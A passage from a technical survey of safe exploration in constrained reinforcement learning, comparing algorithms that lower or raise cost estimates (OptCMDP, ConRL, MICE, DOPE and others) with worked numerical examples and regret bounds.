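b(s, a) = e_c(s, a) + H Σ_s′ e_p(s, a, s′)

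e_c = √(L/n) and e_p = 2√(p̄(1 − p̄)L/n) + 14L/(3n)

The first term, e_c, bounds the error in the average cost after n visits. The second, e_p, bounds the error in p̄, the estimated probability of moving to state s′. L is a logarithmic factor that depends on the size of the problem and the desired confidence. H, the number of steps in an episode, multiplies e_p because each step costs at most 1, so a mistake about the next state can change the cost of the rest of the episode by at most H.

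Before each episode, the agent solves the CMDP defined by r̃, c̃ and p̄. It can do this with a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these probabilities, so the budget becomes a single linear inequality and the algorithm needs no multiplier.

A bonus large enough for the proof is very large in practice. Suppose episodes last 10 steps and the environment has two states, each equally likely to come next. Even with L = 1, b is about 3 after 100 visits, although no single step can cost more than 1. It takes roughly 600 visits for b to fall below 1. Until then, the action's lowered cost is zero or less whatever the agent has observed, so the constraint does little to keep the agent from choosing it.

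### Why the best policy stays available

The proof begins with an event that has a probability of at least 1 − δ, for a δ the designer chooses: in every episode, all the true costs, rewards and transition probabilities lie within their error limits. When this holds, the lowered cost of every policy π is at most its true cost:

J̃_c(π) ≤ J_c(π)

At each step, the estimate can be too high because the average cost is wrong or because the agent has misjudged where it will go next. The bonus is at least as large as these two errors combined, so subtracting it at each step keeps the estimated total from rising above the true total.

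The best policy π* has a true cost of at most d, so its lowered cost is also at most d, and the linear program can always choose it. By the same reasoning, raised rewards never understate what a policy earns. If π_k is the policy the agent chooses in episode k, then:

J̃_r(π_k) ≥ J̃_r(π*) ≥ J_r(π*)

Two limits follow. The first uses this inequality, and the second uses the fact that π_k appears to be within budget:

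J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k) ≤ J̃_r(π_k) − J_r(π_k)

J_c(π_k) − d ≤ J_c(π_k) − J̃_c(π_k)

The right-hand sides are the agent's errors about the policy it is about to run. These errors limit how much reward the agent can lose and how far it can exceed the budget, and running the policy produces data that shrink them. As with a visit-count bonus, they shrink fast enough that the total lost reward and total budget violation both grow only like √K over K episodes.

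With a reward bonus alone, the argument fails at the first inequality for π_k, because π* may appear to exceed the budget. The agent at the bridge then loses 1 unit of reward in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to K.

Lowered costs also never understate the Slater margin. In the bridge example, the true margin is 0.1, because crossing every time leaves that much of the budget unused. The plain estimates give a margin of zero, and the lowered ones give 0.2 if the agent treats negative costs as zero. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses lowered costs for an upper bound on the margin and computes a lower bound from separate, higher cost estimates. A designer who wants to cap λ needs the lower bound on the margin, because using double the true margin halves the ceiling on λ*.

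### Four algorithms and their bounds

Efroni and colleagues also analyse three companion algorithms. OptCMDP plans with the most favourable plausible transition model instead of adding a bonus for transition errors. OptDual-CMDP does the same but replaces the constraint with a multiplier. OptPrimalDual-CMDP uses the bonus b and a multiplier, and improves its policy in small steps instead of solving a planning problem in each episode.

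The table gives their bounds for a single constraint, omitting logarithmic factors and any terms that do not grow with K. S is the number of states, B is the largest number of states one action can lead to, and Λ is the upper bound on λ* from the Slater condition.

| Algorithm | Total lost reward | Total violation | Can cautious episodes offset violations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²√(SBK) | H²√(SBK) | No |
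| OptCMDP-bonus | H²√(SBK) | H²√(SBK) | No |
| OptDual-CMDP | H√((SBH² + Λ²)K) | (1 + 1/Λ)H²√(SBK) | Yes |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | H²√((SB + Λ²)K) | (1 + 1/Λ)H²√(SBK) + H²√K | Yes |

All four totals grow like √K, so running four times as many episodes halves the average loss and the average violation. Only the two algorithms without a multiplier have a bound on strong violation. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a multiplier method could have such a bound, and Müller and colleagues later showed that it could with their damped method.

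These formulas omit A, the number of actions. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) restate the bound for the first two algorithms as H²√(S²AK). With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the bound is 2,000√K. An episode costs at most 10, so K episodes cost at most 10K, and the bound is lower than that only when K exceeds 40,000.

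The omitted constant term is a bigger problem for OptCMDP-bonus. In the same small environment, it is about 440 million, compared with 53,000 for OptCMDP, so the bound would become informative only after some 44 million episodes. The term is so large because the bonus can push the estimated total cost of an episode far below zero. Rounding negative values up to zero, as OptPrimalDual-CMDP does, would help, but Efroni and colleagues found no clear way to include that step in a linear program. The theory is therefore good evidence that lowering cost estimates prevents lockouts, but it gives poor guidance on how much to lower them.

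### Two related methods

Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020) independently developed nearly the same method in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*. Their algorithm, ConRL, also adds one count-based bonus to the reward and subtracts it from every cost. Efroni and colleagues make the bonus large enough for every policy, which means adding up the possible errors over all next states, but Brantley and colleagues require it to cover only the errors that affect the value of π*. For one fixed policy, overestimates and underestimates of the transition probabilities partly cancel, so a smaller bonus is enough.

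After any number of episodes k, ConRL's average lost reward and average violation are both at most about H^2.5 S√(A/k). Brantley and colleagues' definition of violation lets cautious episodes offset dangerous ones, but their proof bounds each episode's excess by a nonnegative quantity, so the same bound also holds for strong violation.

The experiments tested ConRL on two gridworlds with 30 steps per episode. In one, a Mars rover had to reach a goal without crashing into rocks. In the other, the agent had to push a box to a goal while keeping it out of corners. Both tasks required exploration because the agent received no reward before reaching the goal. ConRL learned them in far fewer episodes than two earlier constrained methods, ApproPO and RCPO, and had a much lower total cost during training.

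This does not establish that lowering the cost estimates was responsible, because neither baseline explores deliberately and the tests did not include a version of ConRL with a bonus on the reward alone. The tests also used a Lagrangian approximation instead of the linear program, and a multiplier makes a lockout less likely.

*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list. It describes the transitions with m known features, as Yu, Bae and Lee do. Its algorithm, OPDOP, adds a bonus to the estimates of both the reward and a safety signal that must stay above a minimum. Raising the estimate of this signal is equivalent to lowering the estimate of a cost. The bonus is large for combinations of features that the agent has rarely seen. If every state and action has its own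 feature, the bonus reduces to a constant divided by √(n + 1).

OPDOP's lost reward and violation are both at most about mH³√K, whatever the number of states. For a finite table of states, a specialised version has a bound of H³S√(AK), which is H times larger than OptCMDP-bonus's. Its violations can also cancel, with episodes under the limit offsetting episodes over it. But each episode needs only a short policy update instead of a linear program.

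### What a finite multiplier changes

An agent with a multiplier compares policies by score and does not rule any out. At the bridge, it weighs 1 unit of extra task reward against 0.3 units of extra estimated cost, so without a bonus it crosses whenever λ is below 3.3. A reward bonus of 1/√2 with β = 1 raises this threshold to 5.7, so at λ = 4 the reward bonus alone is enough to bring the agent back to the bridge.

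When λ is above 5.7, the lockout returns, and it can be permanent because the default route costs exactly the budget, so λ never falls while the agent stays on it. The designer could raise β, but the value needed depends on λ, which the designer does not control.

Lowering the cost deals with this automatically. In the agent's score at each step, with b added to the reward and subtracted from the cost:

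r + b − λ(c − b) = r + (1 + λ)b − λc

Lowering the cost by b therefore has the same effect on the policy as a curiosity bonus whose coefficient β grows with λ. The two differ slightly if the algorithm rounds negative costs up to zero. At λ = 6, the reward bonus alone gives the bridge a score 0.1 below the default route's. Lowering the cost as well adds 6 × 0.71, or about 4.2, so the agent crosses.

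This suggests that when the bonus measures uncertainty about cost, β should rise and fall with the multiplier. A designer could do this without changing the cost estimates, by using b as the bonus and resetting β to 1 + λ after every dual update. The policy would learn from the same combined signal, and the measured costs would stay unaltered for monitoring.

### What the agent pays for optimism

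The bonus lowers the cost estimate of a bad bridge as much as that of a good one. Suppose the bridge really costs 0.5, the default route's cost is known exactly, and the agent subtracts 1/√n. The bridge appears to be within budget until the agent has crossed it 12 times and gone over budget by a total of 3.6 units. If the factor L from the theory is set to 20, the agent subtracts √(20/n) instead, crosses 223 times, and goes over by 67 units. The agent goes over budget by a similar amount for every unfamiliar action that looks rewarding enough to try.

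The bounds limit the sum of such violations, but not when they happen or how bad any one of them is. Brantley and colleagues accept that exploration without data from another source will sometimes break a constraint. They consider this tolerable when an advertiser overspends a monthly budget, but think it calls for careful review when a self-driving car could injure its passengers. In such cases they suggest collecting some data in advance, even at considerable expense. Yu and colleagues likewise consider these methods unsuitable where a single violation can do serious harm, and their own algorithm raises the cost estimates instead.

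Planning for less than the full budget can offset some of the optimism in the cost estimates. In one version of ConRL, the agent has a fixed cost budget for all of training and plans as if it were slightly smaller. With a budget of 1,000 units for 5,000 episodes and a bound of 100 on the total violation, the agent plans for 0.18 units per episode instead of 0.2. The total cost then stays within 1,000 with high probability, although single episodes can still exceed 0.2. The method requires a null action with zero reward and zero cost, so that some policy always meets the reduced budget.

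*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best reward and at most ε over budget. That number is the best possible even without a constraint. To meet the stricter requirement that the final policy not exceed the budget at all, the algorithm uses a reduced budget and needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) episodes, where ξ is the Slater margin. With 10 steps per episode and ξ = 0.5, that is 400 times as many. This "zero violation" guarantee applies only to the policy returned at the end, so the episodes used to learn it can still go over budget.

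### When a reward bonus already brings the data

A cost critic learns from every visit, whatever led the agent there. If a curiosity bonus already sends the agent to unfamiliar places, the critic may get all the data it needs, and lowering the cost estimates would only add violations. This is true when the bonus is large wherever the cost estimate is uncertain and the algorithm lets the agent reach actions whose costs are uncertain, through spare budget or a moderate λ.

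Visit counts meet the second condition quite well, because the error in an average cost shrinks like 1/√n, as the bonus does. OptCMDP-bonus and ConRL rely on this when they use the same b for reward and cost.

Other bonuses can fade too early. Suppose a bridge causes an accident in 1 of every 100 crossings, on average. A prediction-error bonus based on how the bridge looks may almost vanish after 20 crossings, when the agent has probably not yet seen an accident. The standard error of the estimated accident rate falls to half a percentage point only after about 400 crossings. At 20 crossings, the agent is more likely to underestimate the danger than to overestimate it and avoid the bridge, so lowering its cost estimate would not help. It needs a bonus that lasts as long as its uncertainty about the cost.

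A prediction-error bonus can also be small where the cost estimate is uncertain. An agent that has crossed many sturdy bridges may get almost no bonus for a new one. If the first crossing ends badly, the cost critic rates the bridge as dangerous after a single visit, and the bonus is too small to send the agent back to check. Conversely, a noisy TV can keep producing a large bonus even when watching it is known to be safe.

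Disagreement among several cost critics is a more direct measure of uncertainty about cost. McCarthy and colleagues subtract it from the cost when ORAC chooses its exploratory actions. A designer could equally well add it to the reward with weight λ, as the identity for the policy's score shows. The agent needs a bonus that responds to this uncertainty, and whether the bonus is applied to the reward or the cost matters less, except in the dual update, where the two choices have different effects.

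### Which cost should move the multiplier

The multiplier methods of Efroni and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues update λ with the optimistic estimate. A designer could use the plain estimate or the measured cost instead. Suppose the agent has crossed the bridge twice, with one accident, and η is 0.1. The table shows the average change in λ from one more crossing if each signal comes from the data available beforehand, except for the measured cost:

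| Signal for the dual update | Bridge that really costs 0.1 | Bridge that really costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Plain estimate (0.5) | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Lowered estimate, rounded up to 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Only the measured cost moves λ in the right direction for both bridges. The plain estimate penalizes the agent for crossing a safe bridge, which makes the lockout more likely. The lowered estimate reduces λ while the agent is over budget.

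The effect on the total cost follows from the earlier identity for excess cost. If the dual update uses costs lowered by b, and J_b(π_k) is the total amount subtracted in episode k, then as long as λ does not hit zero or a cap:

Σ_k (J_c(π_k) − d) = (λ_K − λ_0)/η + Σ_k J_b(π_k)

The last term is additional real cost that the multiplier does not reflect. For a single route with a bonus of 1/√n, it adds up to about 200 units over 10,000 episodes, or 0.02 per episode, and this average keeps shrinking as episodes accumulate. But if b comes from the disagreement between neural networks and stops shrinking at 0.1, the agent can settle at a true cost of 0.3 against a budget of 0.2, because the lowered estimate is then exactly 0.2.

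The proofs use the lowered estimate for both the policy and the multiplier λ because using the same function keeps the algebra simple. If λ has a cap, updating it with measured costs would still leave a useful bound on lost reward. The switch adds at most the cap times the total gap between true and lowered costs, and that gap already grows no faster than √K. Measured costs are noisy, since a single crossing costs either 0 or 1, but averaging over a batch of episodes reduces the noise. For an agent that learns from its own episodes, it is therefore better to use lowered costs for the policy and measured costs for the multiplier.

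An algorithm that plans inside a learned model, however, has no measured cost to use. Before each real episode, Liu and colleagues reset λ to zero and run many policy and multiplier updates in the model. They then execute a mixture of the resulting policies. Because λ is reset each time, it cannot become out of date as the bonus fades. The lowered costs still bias λ downwards, so the version for strict budgets subtracts a margin from d.

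Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, apply a similar correction when the agent has to learn the budget itself. Their algorithm, SPOT, builds on OptPrimalDual-CMDP and updates λ with an optimistic estimate of the safety signal. It can set the budget to either end of a confidence interval or to a blend of the two. If the agent knew only that the budget was between 0.15 and 0.25, the cautious choice would be 0.15 and an even blend would be 0.2. Zuo and He conclude that the cautious end reduces violations but also lowers reward. Their bounds support the claim about reward better than the claim about violations. The cautious end has a clearly worse bound on lost reward, but with one constraint the two bounds on violation are almost the same.

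## Whether cost estimates should be raised where the agent is uncertain

A cost critic that learns alongside a policy tends to underestimate costs, and a curiosity bonus sends the agent to the states where that critic has the least data. Some researchers therefore raise cost estimates, either where data are scarce or near places where the agent has already incurred costs. However, an agent that has wrongly ruled out a safe bridge needs a lower cost estimate.

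### How a cost critic comes to underestimate

Suppose ten actions in a state all lead to a future cost of 5, and the critic's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that wants to reduce cost picks the action with the lowest estimate. That estimate is about 3.5 on average, or about 1.9 if the errors are twice as large. The errors are unbiased across all ten actions, but the agent favors actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

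The error then accumulates, because the critic's target for one state includes its estimate for the next. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an underestimate of 0.15 at every step can add up to about 15 units, more than half the budget of 25 that many benchmarks use.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, extend this argument to policies that learn by small gradient steps. Each step moves the policy towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. They consider a policy that is over budget and minimises estimated cost, but the same effect applies to a policy that maximises r − λc whenever the multiplier λ is above zero.

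Gao and colleagues also measured the bias in two algorithms: the multiplier method with extra control terms that Stooke and colleagues proposed, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy and checks the new policy's predicted cost against the budget. The critics' estimates were consistently lower than the average cost of 1,000 episodes. The selection effect may not explain the whole gap, because both algorithms train their critics on the current policy's own episodes, without taking a minimum over actions. A network whose estimates start near zero will also underestimate positive costs until training raises them enough.

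### When the multiplier can correct the error

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which studies learning from a fixed dataset, explains why errors matter more in cost estimates than in reward estimates. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but an agent compares the cost critic's estimate with a budget, so the size of the estimate matters too.

A multiplier that responds to measured cost removes part of this problem. If the critic estimates every cost at half its true value, λ settles at twice its usual value and the policy stays the same. But the multiplier cannot correct an error that is larger in some states than in others, and a curiosity bonus tends to produce such errors.

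In the three-route example with the ledge added, let the bonus weight β be 0.4. Before subtracting cost, the shortcut is worth 4.6, the ledge 3.2 and the known route 1. With correct costs, λ settles at 3.6, and the agent takes the shortcut in one episode out of five and the known route in the rest, for a task return of 1.4. If the critic instead estimates the unfamiliar ledge's cost as 0.5 when it is really 1, the ledge scores higher than the shortcut once λ passes 2.8. λ keeps rising to 4.4, where the ledge ties with the known route. The agent then uses its whole cost budget on the ledge, and the task return falls to 0.8. The measured cost is exactly on budget, so the cost curve doesn't reveal the error, which lasts until visits to the ledge correct the critic.

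### Using the higher of several estimates

The simplest correction trains several cost critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Don't Trade Off Safety* adds a multiple of the critics' standard deviation to their average:

average of the cost critics + k × their standard deviation

If two critics predict 3 and 5, this gives 6 for k = 2, whereas ORAC would subtract the same amount and get 2. The higher estimate makes the agent safer, but leaves it fewer policies to choose from. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest prediction instead, which would be 5 here, so that a single low estimate cannot make an action look safe. The paper describes this as a heuristic. (COX-Q raises its estimates in a related way when Li and colleagues discard the lowest cost quantiles.)

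Disagreement between cost critics does not reveal errors they share. On two navigation tasks, Gao and colleagues used the larger of two critics' cost estimates. This reduced the underestimation of cost but did not eliminate it, which they attribute to correlation between the two networks.

### A memory of dangerous states

Their own method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds to the cost of states that resemble ones where the agent has already incurred costs. It works as follows:

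1. The agent collects episodes with its current policy and stores every state in which the cost was positive. A fixed random projection f compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving distances.
2. For each state s that the agent visits, MICE finds the 10 nearest stored states and computes how similar they are to s.
3. It turns these similarities into an additional cost, which the critic learns along with the real one.

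The additional cost, called c_mem here, is:

c_mem(s) = √(Σ_j ξ / (‖f(s) − f_j‖² + ξ))

The f_j are the 10 nearest stored states, and ξ is the constant 0.001 (not the Slater margin). If s coincides with all ten, c_mem is √10, or about 3.2. If s is 0.1 away from each, c_mem is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. MICE then normalises these values.

The sum under the square root acts as a count of visits to dangerous places, and c_mem increases as this count grows. A curiosity bonus such as 1/√N shrinks as its count grows.

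The critic's target for a state and action becomes:

c + ζ c_mem + γ × (estimate for the next state and action)

The weight ζ controls the size of the correction. (Gao and colleagues call it β, but here β is the bonus weight.) In the version with a multiplier, the raised cost also enters the dual update. Whatever MICE adds to the cost in that update becomes unused budget for as long as the correction lasts, by the identity for excess cost with the sign reversed.

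MICE mainly keeps dangerous states that the previous policy visited, so the memory matches the agent's current behaviour. Gao and colleagues argue that the memory also stops the agent from forgetting old dangers and returning to them. These aims conflict to some extent, because a policy that avoids a hazard stops adding examples of it.

### How the correction shrinks

MICE adjusts ζ after each update n:

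ζ ← max(0, γⁿ(ζ − α ε / c_mem))

Here α is the critic's step size and ε is the critic's estimate minus the true cost. Nobody knows the true cost, so MICE approximates it with the discounted cost of sampled episodes. If the critic underestimates the cost, ε is negative and the bracket grows. With ζ = 1, α = 0.1, ε = −2 and c_mem = 0.5, the bracket is 1.4.

The factor γⁿ then reduces the result by a larger proportion at each update. With γ = 0.99, the new ζ is 1.39 at the first update, 0.51 at the hundredth and less than 0.01 at the five-hundredth, even though the critic's error is the same each time. The published rule therefore eventually removes the correction, whether or not the critic's estimates are still wrong. If the error were zero throughout, ζ would fall to 12% of its starting value after 20 updates and below 1% after 30.

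Because this schedule shrinks the additional cost to zero, the update eventually behaves like the ordinary one, which is known to converge. Gao and colleagues use this to prove that the critic's estimates converge to the correct cost values with probability 1. The theorem assumes a finite problem, a table with a separate entry for each state and action, suitably decreasing step sizes, and infinitely many visits to every state and action, including the dangerous ones that MICE is supposed to keep the agent away from. It does not cover neural networks. It concerns the critic's accuracy, so it does not guarantee that the policy becomes optimal or that fewer violations occur during training.

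A second theorem limits how far one policy update can exceed the budget:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d − I + √(2φ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²

I is the total discounted additional cost that the new policy incurs, φ is the largest policy change allowed, and ε_c is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. Adding this cost therefore has the same effect as lowering the budget by I. But with the experiments' settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term of the bound is 1,400 times ε_c. Even if ε_c were 0.1, that term would be 140, while the budget is 25, so we can learn little about actual costs from the bound.

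### What the MICE experiments found

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated robot tasks with six random seeds each. In four tasks, a robot had to reach goals or circle a point without entering hazards or crossing boundaries, and in the other four it had to run without breaking a speed limit. They compared MICE to the multiplier method with control terms; CUP, which alternates between improving reward and moving the policy back within budget; and Saute and Simmer, which give the agent its remaining safety budget as an extra input.

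MICE reduced violations on the navigation tasks and earned about as much reward as the baselines or more. On the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within budget throughout training, while Saute and Simmer were about as safe but earned less reward. In separate tests, adding MICE to CPO and to the multiplier method made each safer with little loss of reward.

MICE's measured estimation error was close to zero, while the baselines' cost estimates remained too low. MICE was also more accurate than using the larger of two critics' estimates, and it had fewer constraint violations. This is good evidence that the correction works as designed, but the small error is partly a result of the method's design, since MICE uses sampled episode costs to adjust ζ.

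An ablation replaced the additional cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. The agents earned less reward, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. A constant added to every estimate cancels out when the agent compares two actions in the same state, so it doesn't help the agent locate danger. The ablation supports putting the additional cost near known hazards, but the constants also didn't adapt to the critic's error, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of placement. A uniform cost that varied with the measured error would have been a fairer comparison.

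None of these agents had a curiosity bonus. MICE has an important limitation for curious agents, because c_mem is close to zero in a new place that resembles no stored danger, however uncertain the critic is.

### An earlier search for additional costs

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, had already shown that an additional cost can make a policy safer, though they attributed violations to the cost function rather than the critic. With a budget of zero in Safety Gym, neither CPO nor an ordinary multiplier method learned to avoid violations completely. Lowering the budget to −1 stopped CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward, and it didn't help the multiplier method. Adding a cost for every step towards a hazard also made CPO very cautious.

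They then searched for a better cost automatically. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters that took input only from the hazard sensors. In each round, they trained both algorithms with each of 50 candidates, kept the best 10% of the networks and randomly changed those networks' parameters to produce the next round's candidates. Seven rounds amount to about 700 training runs.

When the winning cost was added to the original one, both algorithms converged to policies with no violations, including on three combinations of task and obstacle that the search had not used, but they earned less reward than with the original cost alone. With a four-legged robot, CPO failed to learn the task, and only the multiplier method learned a useful policy without violations.

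The winning cost was positive in a ring around each hazard. A hand-made safety margin three times the usual size also eliminated violations, but it reduced reward more. The result applies to the final policies, so the agents could still hit hazards during training and throughout the search. That limits its use for safe exploration, but like MICE, it suggests that the area around a known danger is a good place to add a cost.

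### Novelty as a cost

Novelty is another possible reason to raise a cost. Suppose a designer adds i to the reward with weight β and the same i to the cost with weight w. The agent's score at each step is:

r + βi − λ(c + wi) = r + (β − λw)i − λc

The two uses of novelty partly cancel. With β = 1 and w = 0.25, the agent seeks new states when λ is below 4, ignores novelty when λ is 4, and avoids new states when λ is above 4. In the policy's objective, the additional cost only changes the bonus weight, and can make it negative. It would be more useful to raise the cost with a signal that measures uncertainty about cost and to use a different signal for curiosity.

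Two 2026 papers by Tetteh and Fleming report an experiment in which RND novelty affected only the multiplier. *Seeing Before Colliding* mainly studied whether an image model's danger scores could help a simulated race car avoid barriers, and tested novelty as a substitute for those scores. A few months later, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* described the same runs in more detail and interpreted them more cautiously.

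The car's observation consisted of 44 numbers from its sensors. The RND error was converted to a value between 0 and 1, and the average over each training epoch, ν, entered the dual update. In place of the usual J_c − d, the update used:

(J_c − d) + 0.01(ν − 0.5)

The environment's own cost still defined the constraint, with a budget of 25. In all six runs, ν stayed between 0.007 and 0.030, so the novelty term was about −0.005. The smallest gap between measured cost and budget was 0.41, more than 80 times as large. The term never changed the direction of an update and barely moved λ. It also slightly relaxed the budget when novelty was low, which is the opposite of caution.

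Every run finished over budget:

| Track | Final costs in three runs | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 42.0, 58.2, 86.9 | 25 |
| Level 2 | 43.6, 29.8, 63.7 | 25 |

An ordinary Lagrangian learner went over budget in four of its six runs on the same tracks and had slightly higher average costs. The comparison was not matched, but it gives no reason to think novelty caused the failure.

### Two explanations of the same runs

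In the earlier paper, Tetteh and Fleming state confidently that the RND predictor memorised the car's small range of sensor readings almost immediately, leaving a signal too weak to be useful. They conclude that a safety signal needs to carry meaning about danger, as the image model's scores do. They also describe the settings as matched.

The later paper offers rapid learning by the predictor only as a possible explanation. Tetteh and Fleming say they never measured whether novelty was related to cost from step to step, and call their interpretation "untested". They also say the comparison was not matched, because the RND runs lacked the reward shaping and confidence weighting of the image-model runs.

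The later account is more convincing, partly because the image model's scores had almost no effect on the multiplier λ either. Across 189 runs, removing the additional term from the recorded updates changed λ by at most 0.00036. The weight of 0.01 is enough to explain this. Even if every state had been completely novel (ν = 1), the term would have been only 0.005, so a stronger novelty signal could not have made a difference.

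Even with a larger weight, the signal could only have acted like a change to the budget, because an average over a whole epoch doesn't show which states were new. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about raising the cost of individual uncertain states. A proper test would add the signal to the cost at each step, with a weight large enough to matter, and compare that agent with an otherwise identical one without the signal.

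### Can the agent learn that a place it avoids is safe?

The strongest objection to raised costs is that they can stop the agent from collecting the data that would lower them. Suppose the bridge from the previous section really costs 0.1, the budget is 0.2, and the agent adds 1/√n to its estimate after n crossings. Even if the observed average were 0.1, the agent would need 100 crossings before the raised estimate fell to 0.2. If its only other route costs exactly 0.2, the agent is locked out of the bridge, just as it would be after an unlucky early accident.

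Spare budget again prevents the lockout. If the other route costs nothing and the bridge's observed average cost stays at 0.1, the bridge's raised cost after one crossing is 1.1, and the agent can cross in 18% of episodes. It can cross in 67% of episodes after 25 crossings and in every episode after 100. The agent takes about 142 episodes to get from the first crossing to the hundredth. If the bridge really cost 0.5, the agent would still stay within budget, provided that the raised estimate was never below the true cost. The optimistic agent in the previous section went 3.6 units over budget to learn the same thing.

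In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found that the objection matters in practice when they implemented OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm that raises cost estimates and adds a bonus to rewards. The algorithm kept using its safe starting policy for so long that it lost a great deal of reward.

DOPE adds a bonus b to each cost, essentially the same bonus that Efroni and colleagues subtract. It is optimistic about rewards and transitions, adding a much larger bonus to the reward and planning with the most favourable plausible transition model. The reward bonus is at least (H/ξ)b, where H is the number of steps in an episode and ξ is now the amount of budget that the starting policy leaves unused.

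The bonus has to be so large because it must outweigh the cost increase in the agent's score. A reward bonus B and a cost increase b change that score by B − λb, so exploration remains attractive only if B exceeds λb. With rewards between 0 and 1, H/ξ is also an upper bound on the optimal multiplier for the task alone, so a bonus of (H/ξ)b offsets the cost increase at any λ up to that bound.

With high probability, every policy that DOPE runs is within budget, and its total lost reward grows like √K over K episodes. In two small simulated problems, it never exceeded the budget and lost less reward than OptPess-LP. But it first has to run only the starting policy for about S²AH⁴/ξ² episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and ξ = 0.5, that is 16 million episodes, even without constants and logarithmic factors.

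SOOPER answers the objection more practically. The agent only has to certify that it can retreat to the prior policy after the next action, not everything its exploring policy might do later. In the earlier example, the prior policy took over because the pessimistic total was 8.5 against a budget of 8. If data from nearby states lower that total to 7.9, the agent can take the action. Doing so produces more data, which may make the next step possible.

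Wendl and colleagues prove that the set of safe policies grows in this way until it matches the set that an agent with full knowledge would consider safe. ActSafe widens its safe set too, but SOOPER's proof also limits the reward lost during exploration. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and a prior policy whose future cost, from every state, is no higher than that of the best policy within budget. The second assumption is hard to meet for a curious agent, because a policy from old data or a simulator may not return the agent to safety from a state unlike any seen there.

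### Novelty and danger are different reasons to raise a cost

The designs in this section raise costs for different reasons, and they fail in different places:

| Situation | Raise the cost where data are few | Raise the cost near recorded danger |
|---|---|---|
| New and harmless | Too cautious until data arrive | No unnecessary caution |
| New and dangerous | Protects the agent on the first visit | Protects it only if the place resembles a recorded danger |
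| Familiar and dangerous | Adds little, because the estimate is already accurate | Creates a safety margin, at some cost in reward |

Raising cost estimates based on recorded danger helps when the critic keeps underestimating hazards the agent has already met, but it gives a curious agent little protection from new ones. For new hazards, the increase should depend on uncertainty about cost, which can remain after novelty has faded. On the earlier bridge, where 1 crossing in 100 ends in an accident, an agent that has crossed 20 times without one has recorded no danger and may get almost no novelty signal. An increase of 1/√n, where n is the number of crossings, would still add 0.22 to its cost estimate, so an agent with a budget of 0.2 could not always cross.
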